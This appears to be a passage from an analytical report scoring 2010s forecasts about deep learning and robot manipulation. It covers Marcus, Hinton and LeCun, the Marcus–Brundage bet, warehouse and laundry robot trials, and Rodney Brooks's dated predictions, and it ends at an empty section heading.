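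Marcus warned that deep learning assumes a stable world. A model's training data still ends on a certain date, so the model needs a search tool or further training to learn about later events. He added that engineers could not guarantee how a network would behave in new circumstances. They still can't, although many companies have built products on language models.

Of the surviving weaknesses, the most clearly measured is that "answers often cannot be fully trusted". Marcus's examples in 2018 were mostly image-recognition errors, such as a network identifying a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The usual problem with language models is a confident wrong answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October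 results, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't give the share of all its answers that are wrong. But they show that some of the strongest models often guess when they should admit ignorance. The wide range also suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company builds and trains its model, and that neural networks don't have to guess this often.

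The evidence is less clear on Marcus's larger claim, that deep learning would need other techniques. Models in 2026 often write and run ordinary programs or use software that checks mathematical proofs. Marcus can reasonably count those tools as symbolic. A defender of deep learning can reply that a neural network writes the programs and controls when the tools are used, whereas the symbolic tradition expected people to supply the rules. Both descriptions are accurate, and the 2018 paper described the hybrid too vaguely to decide between them.

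### The split between Hinton and LeCun

Deep-learning researchers also disagreed among themselves. Hinton was optimistic about what machines would do, but in August 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure he had helped create, by which a network uses its errors to adjust its settings. He worried about its dependence on labelled data. Later language models still used back-propagation, but they avoided the shortage of labels by predicting text.

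By the time of GPT-3, Hinton was emphasising the size of networks. In an interview on downes.ca, he said that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about a thousand times smaller than the brain but already wrote plausible text. Asked whether progress required bigger networks or more data, he answered "Both." He also called common sense one of the very important problems still to solve.

LeCun placed much less weight on language. At the Stanford discussion he called it "not that complicated" and not crucial to general intelligence, according to See. He cited orangutans, which he considered almost as intelligent as people although they have no language. In a November 2017 lecture, he had also said that the existing approach to machine learning was incomplete, according to Vodrahalli's notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017). LeCun thought a machine would learn how the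 world works mainly by observing it and predicting what happens next.

LeCun later made this a firm claim about text. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He predicted that even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, trained on text, would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The forecast isn't scored here because it was made after the 2010s, but it shows that a deep-learning pioneer could underestimate learning from text much as the designers of the Winograd challenge had.

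LeCun was wrong about what a machine can learn to say about tables. His mistake doesn't show that text alone can teach a machine to handle them, which was closer to his main concern. Hinton's emphasis on size was the better guide to language, but chatbots provide little evidence about the physical skills that LeCun expected machines to learn by observation.

### How the statements score

The table covers the main public statements. Those that lack a deadline or first-hand wording get no verdict, but the outcome column shows what happened.

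| Statement | Speaker's field | Deadline | Outcome | Date of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2014: a machine should be able to watch a video and tell its story | Deep learning | November 2019 | Missed, achieved later | By February 2024 |
| Hinton, 2015 (paraphrase): machines could have common sense within a decade | Deep learning | May 2025 | No verdict; evidence mixed | None |
| LeCun, by 2015: language understanding is the next big step | Deep learning | None | No verdict; right about direction | From 2018 |
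| Manning, 2015: gains in language might stay modest | Language research | None | No verdict; large gains followed | From 2018 |
| Hinton, 2016: radiologists will stop reading scans | Deep learning | 2021 | Failed | 2021 |
| Ng, 2016: AI can probably automate one-second mental tasks | Deep learning | "Near future" | No verdict; RoBERTa did well on Winograd schemas | 2019 |
| Marcus, 2017: fluent reading and reasoning could be 20 to 50 years away | Cognitive science | 2037 to 2067 | Not yet due | None |
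| Marcus, 2018: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Cognitive science | None | No verdict; progress in language continued | From 2018 |

Only one forecast about a capability, Hinton's on video, meets all four conditions and has come due. He was too optimistic, but one miss can't show that deep-learning researchers in general were. The undated statements suggest that these researchers chose the right subject and that their critics underestimated the method.

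The earliest date in Marcus's range of 20 to 50 years is still a decade away. The exam results suggest that this was too long for reading, though an exam tests only part of reasoning about new situations. He also said "could", so an earlier success would not strictly prove him wrong. In the same IEEE Spectrum feature, the roboticist Rodney Brooks forecast a more demanding milestone, machines as intelligent and conscious as people, and put it well over 100 years away.

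### The bet with Miles Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus accepted a much stricter test in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile on money alone. They point out that Marcus's own probability can't be inferred from the odds.

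The first task resembles Hinton's forecast of ten years earlier. A machine must watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise the story without making anything up. Marcus had proposed a similar challenge in his 2018 paper, so both sides treated understanding a video as a good test of understanding in general. The other tasks include:

- answering questions about a new novel
- learning a new video game within hours
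- writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases
- producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The bet was still open at the end of 2026, with a year to go. A panel of judges will decide it, which may take months. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but the panel will not judge that forecast.

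Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks. Four of them are at the level of the most accomplished people: prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries, and the conversion of published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He needs at least two of those four even if AI manages the other six. Mathematics looks like his best chance. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture in computer science and supplied a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). The bet's mathematics task is slightly different, since it requires a perfect result on 20 papers from different areas of the field.

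He could still lose the bet on the easier tasks. The film summary, short biographies and legal briefs must contain no invented facts, and some leading models still guess often. Video games were also uncertain. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play a game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

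## Robot manipulation: warehouse picking, a Rubik's cube and folded laundry

Language models learned to answer questions about everyday objects before robots could handle many of those objects. In the 2010s researchers tested robots on warehouse goods, office clutter and a Rubik's cube, and even the best robots were slow or often failed. By the end of 2026 some robots could fold laundry for hours with little help, but in a wider test of chores in unfamiliar homes, one leading company's robots failed 44% of the time.

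### Why handling objects is hard

Roboticists have worked on manipulation for more than sixty years. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a computer-controlled arm picking up and stacking blocks. Rodney Brooks recounts this history in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the other common type. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industrial work.

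Contact is one difficulty, because whether a grip holds depends on friction, tiny variations in the surfaces and how much the object bends. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he adds that these forces are extremely difficult to measure or model. A simulation of a robot can therefore look convincing even when its physics is wrong.

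People correct such errors by touch. The neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a woman striking a match before and after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. With numb fingertips she took several times as long, even though she could still see her hands. Most robots have even less sense of touch than she had then.

Soft objects are also difficult because, unlike a wooden block, they can bunch up in countless ways. The robot company Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip.

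Finally, robots had no equivalent of the web text that language models learned from. Nobody had recorded manual work on a comparable scale with the motor commands a robot would need to copy it, so each project in the 2010s had to produce its own data or do without.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon held its first contest for warehouse robots in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 named items from a shelf to a container without human control. The organisers had told the teams in advance which 25 products they would use, including a rubber duck, a spark plug and a packet of fragile biscuits. A robot earned more points for finding an item among others and lost points for dropping, damaging or mixing up items.

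About half of the 26 teams in the first Amazon Picking Challenge scored nothing. The teams picked 36 correct items in total. The winner, a team from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten, and MIT came second with seven. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) put the best robot's speed at about 30 items an hour, with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour and makes very few mistakes.

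Many failures had little to do with grasping. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its own arm because its planning software didn't account for the hose. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to keep the hall's lights from interfering with its sensors. Some rubber ducks came in plastic bags and others didn't, which greatly affected whether a robot could recognise them.

The Berlin team's winning robot picked up objects with suction instead of fingers. Suction needs only one good point of contact, whereas fingers must press on an object from opposing sides. The team also did without motion planning, in which software works out a collision-free path before the arm moves. Their robot instead reacted to its sensors as it moved.

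Correll and colleagues surveyed the participants a few weeks later and heard from 25 teams. On average, the teams ranked perception as the hardest part, just ahead of grasping. Fifteen teams agreed that robots could come into wide use before anyone developed capable, human-like hands, five were neutral, and five somewhat disagreed.

Correll and colleagues wrote that this kind of warehouse work could "believably be automated using existing or near-future technologies", but that it would probably still take substantial scientific progress. They disagreed with Gill Pratt, then at the American defence research agency DARPA, who had said in a 2012 keynote that grasping was a solved problem. They thought this impression came partly from tests with isolated objects on a table. On a full shelf, reaching the object and getting it out are often harder than gripping it.

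The 2016 winner, from Delft in the Netherlands, picked about 100 items an hour. In 2017 the organisers made the contest harder by revealing half of the items less than an hour before each attempt. Amazon then ended the series. In 2025 it introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors that, according to the company, could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item it stocked. "Near-future" is too vague for a verdict, but the forecast was right about the direction of progress, since warehouses became one of the first places where robots handled varied goods. The robots did much of this work with suction cups.

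### Google's robot arms

Google's researchers tried to overcome the shortage of data by having robots practise. Over two months, between 6 and 14 arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick up household and office objects from bins. People switched the robots on and changed the objects, but did not label the attempts. To tell whether it had picked anything up, each robot checked whether its fingers had closed completely. It also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held.

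In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used these attempts to train a neural network. Given a camera image and a possible gripper movement, the network estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The robot compared many possible movements, began the most promising one and repeated the calculation two to five times a second, so it could correct itself if an object rolled away. One of the four researchers, Alex Krizhevsky, had helped build the network behind the sudden improvement in object recognition in 2012.

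The researchers tested the system on objects it had not seen before. They gave the robot 30 attempts to empty a bin and repeated the test four times.

| Method | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Random movements | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed system | 50.8% |
| Network that chose a grasp once and did not adjust it | 33.7% |
| Full method, first eighth of the data | 47.5% |
| Full method, first quarter | 36.7% |
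| Full method, first half | 25.0% |
| Full method, all the data | 17.5% |

The network also learned techniques that nobody had programmed, such as gripping a sponge by pushing one finger into the middle of it. But the comparison with the hand-designed system is somewhat unfair, because that system's camera was about a metre from the table and couldn't make out small, flat objects. Many practical robots avoid this problem with a camera on the wrist.

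The more important result is that each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by a little over a quarter. If that trend had continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would have taken roughly 300 million attempts, or about 65 years with the same robots. This estimate is rough, partly because a better network chose the movements in later attempts, which made them more useful for training. But it shows why the experiment could encourage both people who believed in data and people who doubted there would ever be enough.

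Levine and colleagues expected more data to help further, and they hoped that robots working in the real world would eventually share what they learned, but they gave no date. They also warned that the network was unlikely to work well on a very different robot, or on shelves, because it had only practised on flat surfaces.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube

OpenAI tried to avoid real-world practice altogether. Its researchers trained a neural network to control a simulated hand for the equivalent of 13,000 years, then used the network to control a real five-fingered hand.

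The main obstacle was that no simulation matched the real hand and cube exactly. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by varying the simulation's physical properties and appearance, and widening the range whenever the network coped well. A network that could handle thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations was more likely to handle the real hand and cube. The real hand kept turning the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

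Ordinary software, not the network, supplied the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The researchers tested each version ten times with the same thorough scramble, which took 26 quarter-turns to undo. They also counted how often the hand got at least halfway.

| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | At least halfway | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
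| Variations chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically widening variations, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically widening variations, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same network | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best result therefore depended on a special cube that transmitted its own state. With cameras alone, the hand never finished the full sequence in these trials. The 20% success rate is also uncertain, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. But the test was harder than a typical puzzle, because almost every scramble needs fewer than 26 quarter-turns.

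OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, but the public didn't learn of it until the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on the hand, said that OpenAI progressed fastest where it had plenty of data, and that robotics had too little. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said the team had expected to make great progress through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on data that its own systems produced. He had come to believe that training first on large amounts of existing data was a far more efficient way to make a model more capable. He still believed in the robotics team's approach, but thought some components were missing.

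### What researchers expected in the 2010s

Zaremba was describing his expectations after the fact, but in June 2016 OpenAI's leaders had publicly listed a robot that could do basic housework among the organisation's technical goals. They believed learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. They set no deadline, so OpenAI's decision to close its robotics team doesn't make the statement false, but it suggests they underestimated the difficulty.

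In 2010 Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who specialises in learning, and his group programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had not seen before. It succeeded in all 50 trials, but took about 25 minutes per towel. Abbeel later worked at OpenAI and in 2017 co-founded a company that went on to sell software for warehouse picking. The choice of warehouses suggests he thought they would be ready for robots before homes were, though it was a business decision rather than a forecast.

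Goldberg, his colleague at Berkeley, combined learning with older methods. In 2017 his group trained a grasping network on millions of simulated examples, using physics calculations to label whether each grip would hold. Brooks was more sceptical of relying on learning. In March 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with enough computing power keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge. Brooks replied within a week that the successes still depended on people, such as the engineers who had chosen a network design suited to pictures for image recognition.

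Other roboticists also disagreed about deep learning. In 2019 they publicly debated whether its spread was "an impediment to gaining scientific insights into robotics problems", according to Robohub's *The future of robotics research*. The motion was about how to do research, not when robots would become capable.

None of these statements can be scored, because each lacks a deadline or makes no prediction about what robots will do. But they do show that roboticists were not all pessimistic. Pratt thought grasping was already solved, while Correll and colleagues thought work on the hard part had barely begun. Dates are easier to find in Brooks's 2018 list and in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which asked when a robot would be able to fold laundry.

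### Laundry, homes and factories in 2026

Companies have tried to sell laundry robots before. A Japanese firm offered the Laundroid for $16,000 but filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at trade fairs without delivering one. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) gives two reasons why newer companies chose folding. The task tests a robot's sight and fingers, but a mistake does little damage, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard points out. The robot can also stay in one place while people bring it the clothes.

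Three trials from the second half of 2026 come with numbers.

| Robot | Setting and task | Result | Speed or human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano | Folding white towels in a French industrial laundry for 18 hours | 99.5% success | 68% of a worker's output per hour |
| Sunday's Memo | Folding 1,860 garments in 20 homes | No hardware failures | No remote control for 99.8% of working time |
| Figure's robots, running Helix 2.5 | Folding towels, making beds and tidying in 30 unfamiliar homes | 237 successes in 420 trials (56%) | No practice or data collection in those homes beforehand |

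Gobano's robot is the clearest evidence of useful speed. DeGeurin reports that it can recognise many of its own mistakes and try again (*Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026). It works at 68% of a person's pace, so in 18 hours it folds about as much as a person does in 12. That is much faster than 25 minutes per towel, but the robot only folded, and it handled one kind of object in one place.

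Memo's trial covered more varied conditions. Sunday, an American start-up, chose the 20 households from a waiting list, and its robots worked there without extra training for each home. Over several weeks they completed 121 folding sessions of about 15 garments each. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that when a person had to take over, they did so for less than three minutes on average. The 99.8% is a share of time, so it doesn't show how many garments the robot folded well. In July, Sunday had separately reported a folding success rate of over 99% for Memo in unfamiliar homes. Neither figure shows how fast Memo works, and in August some home robots still needed several minutes per garment.

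Figure's test is the best guide to general ability because it covered several chores. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind and reports that none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.9% of the data used for the model's initial training. A 56% success rate in such conditions is impressive for research but poor for household use. A robot with that chance of success on each chore would complete five in a row only about 6% of the time.

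Figure's video *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two robots opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed in under two minutes. The robots did this at least once, but a viewer can't tell how many attempts came before. In July, Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday, complained that companies use different robots, rooms and objects, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is progressing (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026). He wants companies to state the task, the setting and the amount of extra training or human help. By that standard, the three trials in the table are much better evidence than a video, but their success rates still can't be ranked against each other.

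Human help is especially easy to overlook. Neo, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, can attempt laundry and other chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely and supplies the judgement. Some laundry robots that work by themselves are already on sale, such as Weave Robotics' Isaac, which costs $8,000. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that another company has begun offering house cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco.

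Factories have used robots for decades, but engineers usually arrange the work so that each part arrives in a known position. In 2018 researchers in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, following steps that people had programmed. Newer general-purpose robots have mostly done simpler work. According to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, one of Figure's models worked ten-hour shifts over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is good evidence of endurance, but loading a part doesn't require fitting it to another part or fastening it. There is much more evidence that robots can fold laundry than that they can assemble unfamiliar products.

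### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg measured the shortage of robot data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model that handles text and images, but only about one year to go through the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025. At the current rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

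He considered three ways to close the gap and found problems with each:

- People can operate robots by remote control and record every movement, but this is slow and takes skill.
- Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but remains unreliable for handling objects because small errors in contact matter so much.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise movements of fingers and objects from a flat picture.

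Goldberg's solution was to put robots to work now and collect data from them. Engineers would combine learning with older methods based on geometry and physics to make the robots reliable enough for customers to use. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting machines built this way. In four years, the machines together sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens.

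The figure of 100,000 years illustrates the gap and isn't a forecast. It assumes that companies will keep collecting data at the same rate. If the amount they collected doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, they would pass 100,000 years of data in 17 years. It also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model and can't use data from other sources. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees with the enthusiasts mainly about how soon.

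There is already evidence that a robot doesn't have to learn everything from its own experience. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained versions of its model π0.5 with different kinds of data left out. Its own mobile robots supplied only about 400 hours of data. In tests that went beyond the training data, the full model followed instructions correctly 94% of the time. That fell to 80% without pictures and text from the web, and to 33% without data from stationary robots in many other homes. Web data made almost no difference in more familiar tests, so it seems to help mostly when a robot meets something new. These figures measure how often the robot followed instructions, which is easier than completing the task.

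### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks doubted that companies were collecting the right data, however much they had. Many hoped to train humanoid robots mainly on videos of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, for example, announced a partnership with a property firm that owned more than 100,000 homes, where Figure could record such videos. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people's manual skill within decades. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* predicted that robots' usable dexterity would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

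Brooks began with the successes that inspired these companies. Neural networks learned to recognise speech from recordings that engineers had already processed. The engineers cut the signal into short frames and separated it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone companies had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Networks for images also had a structure suited to pictures. Brooks concluded that learning worked because people had already found a good way to capture and prepare the data. Nobody has done this yet for touch. A video shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel.

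Brooks also drew on a list of the weaknesses of training robots by remote control, written by Benjie Holson, his colleague at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI. The people controlling the robot get little sense of force or touch, can do little more than open and close its fingers, and are precise only to perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson pointed out that this is good enough for folding towels and T-shirts, because a robot can pinch and pull the cloth and check the result with a camera. The folding successes of 2026 therefore don't refute Brooks, since Holson had already explained why folding should be among the easier tasks. Holson proposed harder ones, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

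The weakest part of the argument is the analogy with language. Brooks acknowledges that most researchers expected a machine to need experience of the physical world before it could use language well, and that he too was surprised when language models succeeded without it. Robotics experts could now be making the same mistake about touch, but a robot has to apply the force needed to open a jar, not just describe it as a chatbot does.

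Figure argues that robots need more data, and more varied data. *Introducing Index* describes an app that collects recordings of everyday physical tasks directly from people. The strongest support for this approach so far is Helix 2.5, which succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version with the same hardware and task data but no initial training on Index. Data from people clearly helped robots in unfamiliar homes, which is more than Brooks's essay would lead a reader to expect. The test doesn't show whether the same method will work for tasks that depend on touch.

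Some researchers who favour training robots on data agree with Brooks that video is not enough. At a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data would solve their field. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data would be critical. Aude Billard, Frank Park and MIT's Leslie Kaelbling argued for mathematical models, and Animesh Garg favoured a combination. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus's group records fingertip pressure and muscle movements as volunteers cook, and Tedrake said robots would need sensors for force and touch. Sunday trains Memo with a glove whose sensors are arranged almost like those in the robot's hand. If robots trained this way learn to do up buttons and clean their own hands, Brooks will have been right that they needed touch data, but wrong about how long it would take to provide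 it.

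## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of 2018

Years before he wrote about humanoids and touch, Brooks put dates on his doubts about robots in a list of predictions published on 1 January 2018. The list covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95, and has done so every year so far.

Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which by then had delivered more than 20 million floor-cleaning home robots. He had also founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of two-armed robots to factories.

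Brooks used three kinds of date:

- NET, or "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before that year.
- BY means that it will have happened by that year.
- NIML, or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

Brooks based his dates on how much of each technology already existed. He thought a technology was a long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, but might arrive fairly soon if it needed only gradual improvements to something already in wide use. He also expected people to be slow to adopt even technologies that worked, and gave the example of IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. His own rules of thumb implied that everyone would be using IPv6 by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 its share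 was still only about 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

Fourteen of the predictions concern AI and robotics. The table lists seven of them with Brooks's latest verdicts, several from a mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Not yet due |
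| A robot can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
| A robot gives the elderly physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Right, called 18 months early |
| A robot carries a package the last ten yards, from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right; the second date called 18 months early |
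| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Half achieved in 2023; too optimistic about 2025 |
| People agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| The popular press starts to report that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right |

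In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions on all three subjects had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He found this ironic, because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming, and answered "No and yes." He had predicted that something new would become the big thing in AI, and that researchers had already published papers about it. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer fits that description. But he admitted that he'd had no idea it would be language models, and that he was lucky with the year.

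### What a "no earlier than" date can show

A NET prediction is wrong only if the event comes early. A 2018 prediction that no robot would help the elderly before 2100 would be as correct today as Brooks's NET date of 2028, but less informative. Seven of the eight dates in the table's first four predictions are NET dates. The other is 2040, to which Brooks added "I hope!", so slow progress can't show that any of these predictions was too optimistic until the end of that year.

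Brooks sometimes treated NET dates as estimates of when something would arrive. In mid-2026 he wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were in danger because nobody had demonstrated the ability. But slow progress makes a NET date more likely to be right, so these dates are in danger only if he expected the products to appear at about that time. This explains how he can mark his robot predictions as right and still call himself too optimistic.

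A BY date commits the forecaster to more than a NET ("no earlier than") date does. In 2018 a reader thought Brooks had put dexterous hands and doglike intelligence in the wrong order. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both, so in some sense he hadn't specified an order. But he had also given the hands a BY date of 2040, which put them before the doglike robot, with its NET date of 2048.

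To correct for this weakness, Brooks said in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he might mark a NET prediction as too optimistic if the event still hadn't happened years later. He has since done this for his prediction about a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars.

NET dates are also more informative when other people expect the event much sooner. Brooks had collected 21 forecasts about driverless cars that were circulating in March 2017, mostly from company executives. By January 2021 the dates of twelve had passed, and none of the 21 had come true. By saying "not yet" about driverless cars, Brooks was disagreeing with the industry. It is harder to tell how bold his robot dates were, because he did not present a similar collection of forecasts about robots. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

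### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks scores his own predictions. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, agreed that they had "held up very well", but he was writing about Brooks's own scorecard, so this isn't an independent test. Brooks also has a stake in the outcome because his company, Robust.AI, sells non-humanoid warehouse robots.

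One of Brooks's AI predictions, that academics would be discussing the limits of deep learning by 2017, required no foresight. He published the list on January 1, 2018, and noted then that such discussions were already happening.

Brooks also miscopied a date in his later reviews. In 2018 he predicted that a first, limited driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* and the mid-2026 review give the date as 2021, although he has said that he never changed the original wording. The error does not affect his verdict, because he believed that no such service existed by the start of 2022, but it is a good reason to check his scorecards against the 2018 post.

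His most debatable practice is saying that an event has only seemed to happen. Brooks (2025) introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that looks like what companies promised but secretly depends on people. His main example was Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but get advice from remote staff. The distinction is also useful for remotely controlled home robots. But someone scoring predictions can use it to dismiss almost any inconvenient success, unless they keep to the wording of the original prediction.

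Brooks hasn't always used this freedom in his own favour. He had predicted that driverless taxis, meaning cars with no human help, would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He also admitted that he had been too pessimistic about venture capitalists, who saw through the hype about deep learning sooner than he predicted. He said it was "stupid of me" to have written that prediction out of frustration.

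### The robot predictions rescored

The most disputable of Brooks's robot predictions is the one about moving around a home. He said in January 2026 that no home robot had been able to cope with both clutter and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots because he considered them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful. But his 2018 wording covers any robot that can find its way around, and in 2020 Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and steers around obstacles.

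Spot doesn't clearly prove Brooks wrong, because climbing some stairs is much easier than coping with "just about any" home. But a strict judge should call the laboratory date unproven rather than right, because his reason for excluding such robots is about whether they would make good household products. That matters for the 2030 and 2035 dates but not for a laboratory demonstration.

His prediction about the elderly is safer. Brooks declared it correct before its date because he had seen no robot do even one of the tasks reliably. In January he had acknowledged that a few laboratories had shown robots doing single tasks. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo, for example, have built a humanoid called AIREC that can roll a person onto their side and help them sit up. They had every reason to be hopeful, but they told Reuters in February 2025 that it might be ready for care homes in about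 2030, which is later than Brooks's date.

He was also probably right about delivery, though he exaggerated when he wrote in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated any of the last ten yards. In May 2025 the Swiss company Rivr and the American delivery firm Veho began a small trial in Austin, Texas. A robot with wheels on its four legs carried parcels from a van to customers' front doors, with a Rivr employee nearby. It left the parcels outside, but Brooks had specified inside the front door. The robot in a 2019 film by a carmaker and a humanoid-robot company also took the package only as far as the front step. Even a full demonstration in 2025 would have been consistent with his NET date for the laboratory.

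Nobody can score the prediction about hands yet, and it may remain hard to score after 2030, because when a reader asked Brooks to define a dexterous hand, he joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it. By January 2026 he had seen suction grippers get much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, but had seen very slow progress in hands with jointed fingers.

The robot trials from the second half of 2026 don't overturn any of these verdicts. Figure's test comes closest because it took place in unfamiliar homes. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks had complained that humanoid companies filmed their robots in "homes" that were really film sets with wide, clear walkways, and Figure's test partly answers that complaint. However, its success rate doesn't show whether the robots could manage steps or narrow gaps. Even if the test counted as a laboratory demonstration,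 it would be consistent with Brooks's date, which allowed for one from 2026 onwards. Folding laundry, the other main success of those months, has no bearing on whether robots can lift an elderly person or carry a parcel indoors.

Brooks admits that he expected robots too soon, and comparing his 2018 dates with his later rules shows this mistake. In 2025 he wrote that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, but in 2018 he had allowed only three years between the first laboratory delivery and deployed systems. He adds in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration. If a robot carer needed an idea that was new in 2018, a reliable one would arrive in 2038 at the earliest under these two rules, ten years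 after his NET date.

### The language predictions rescored

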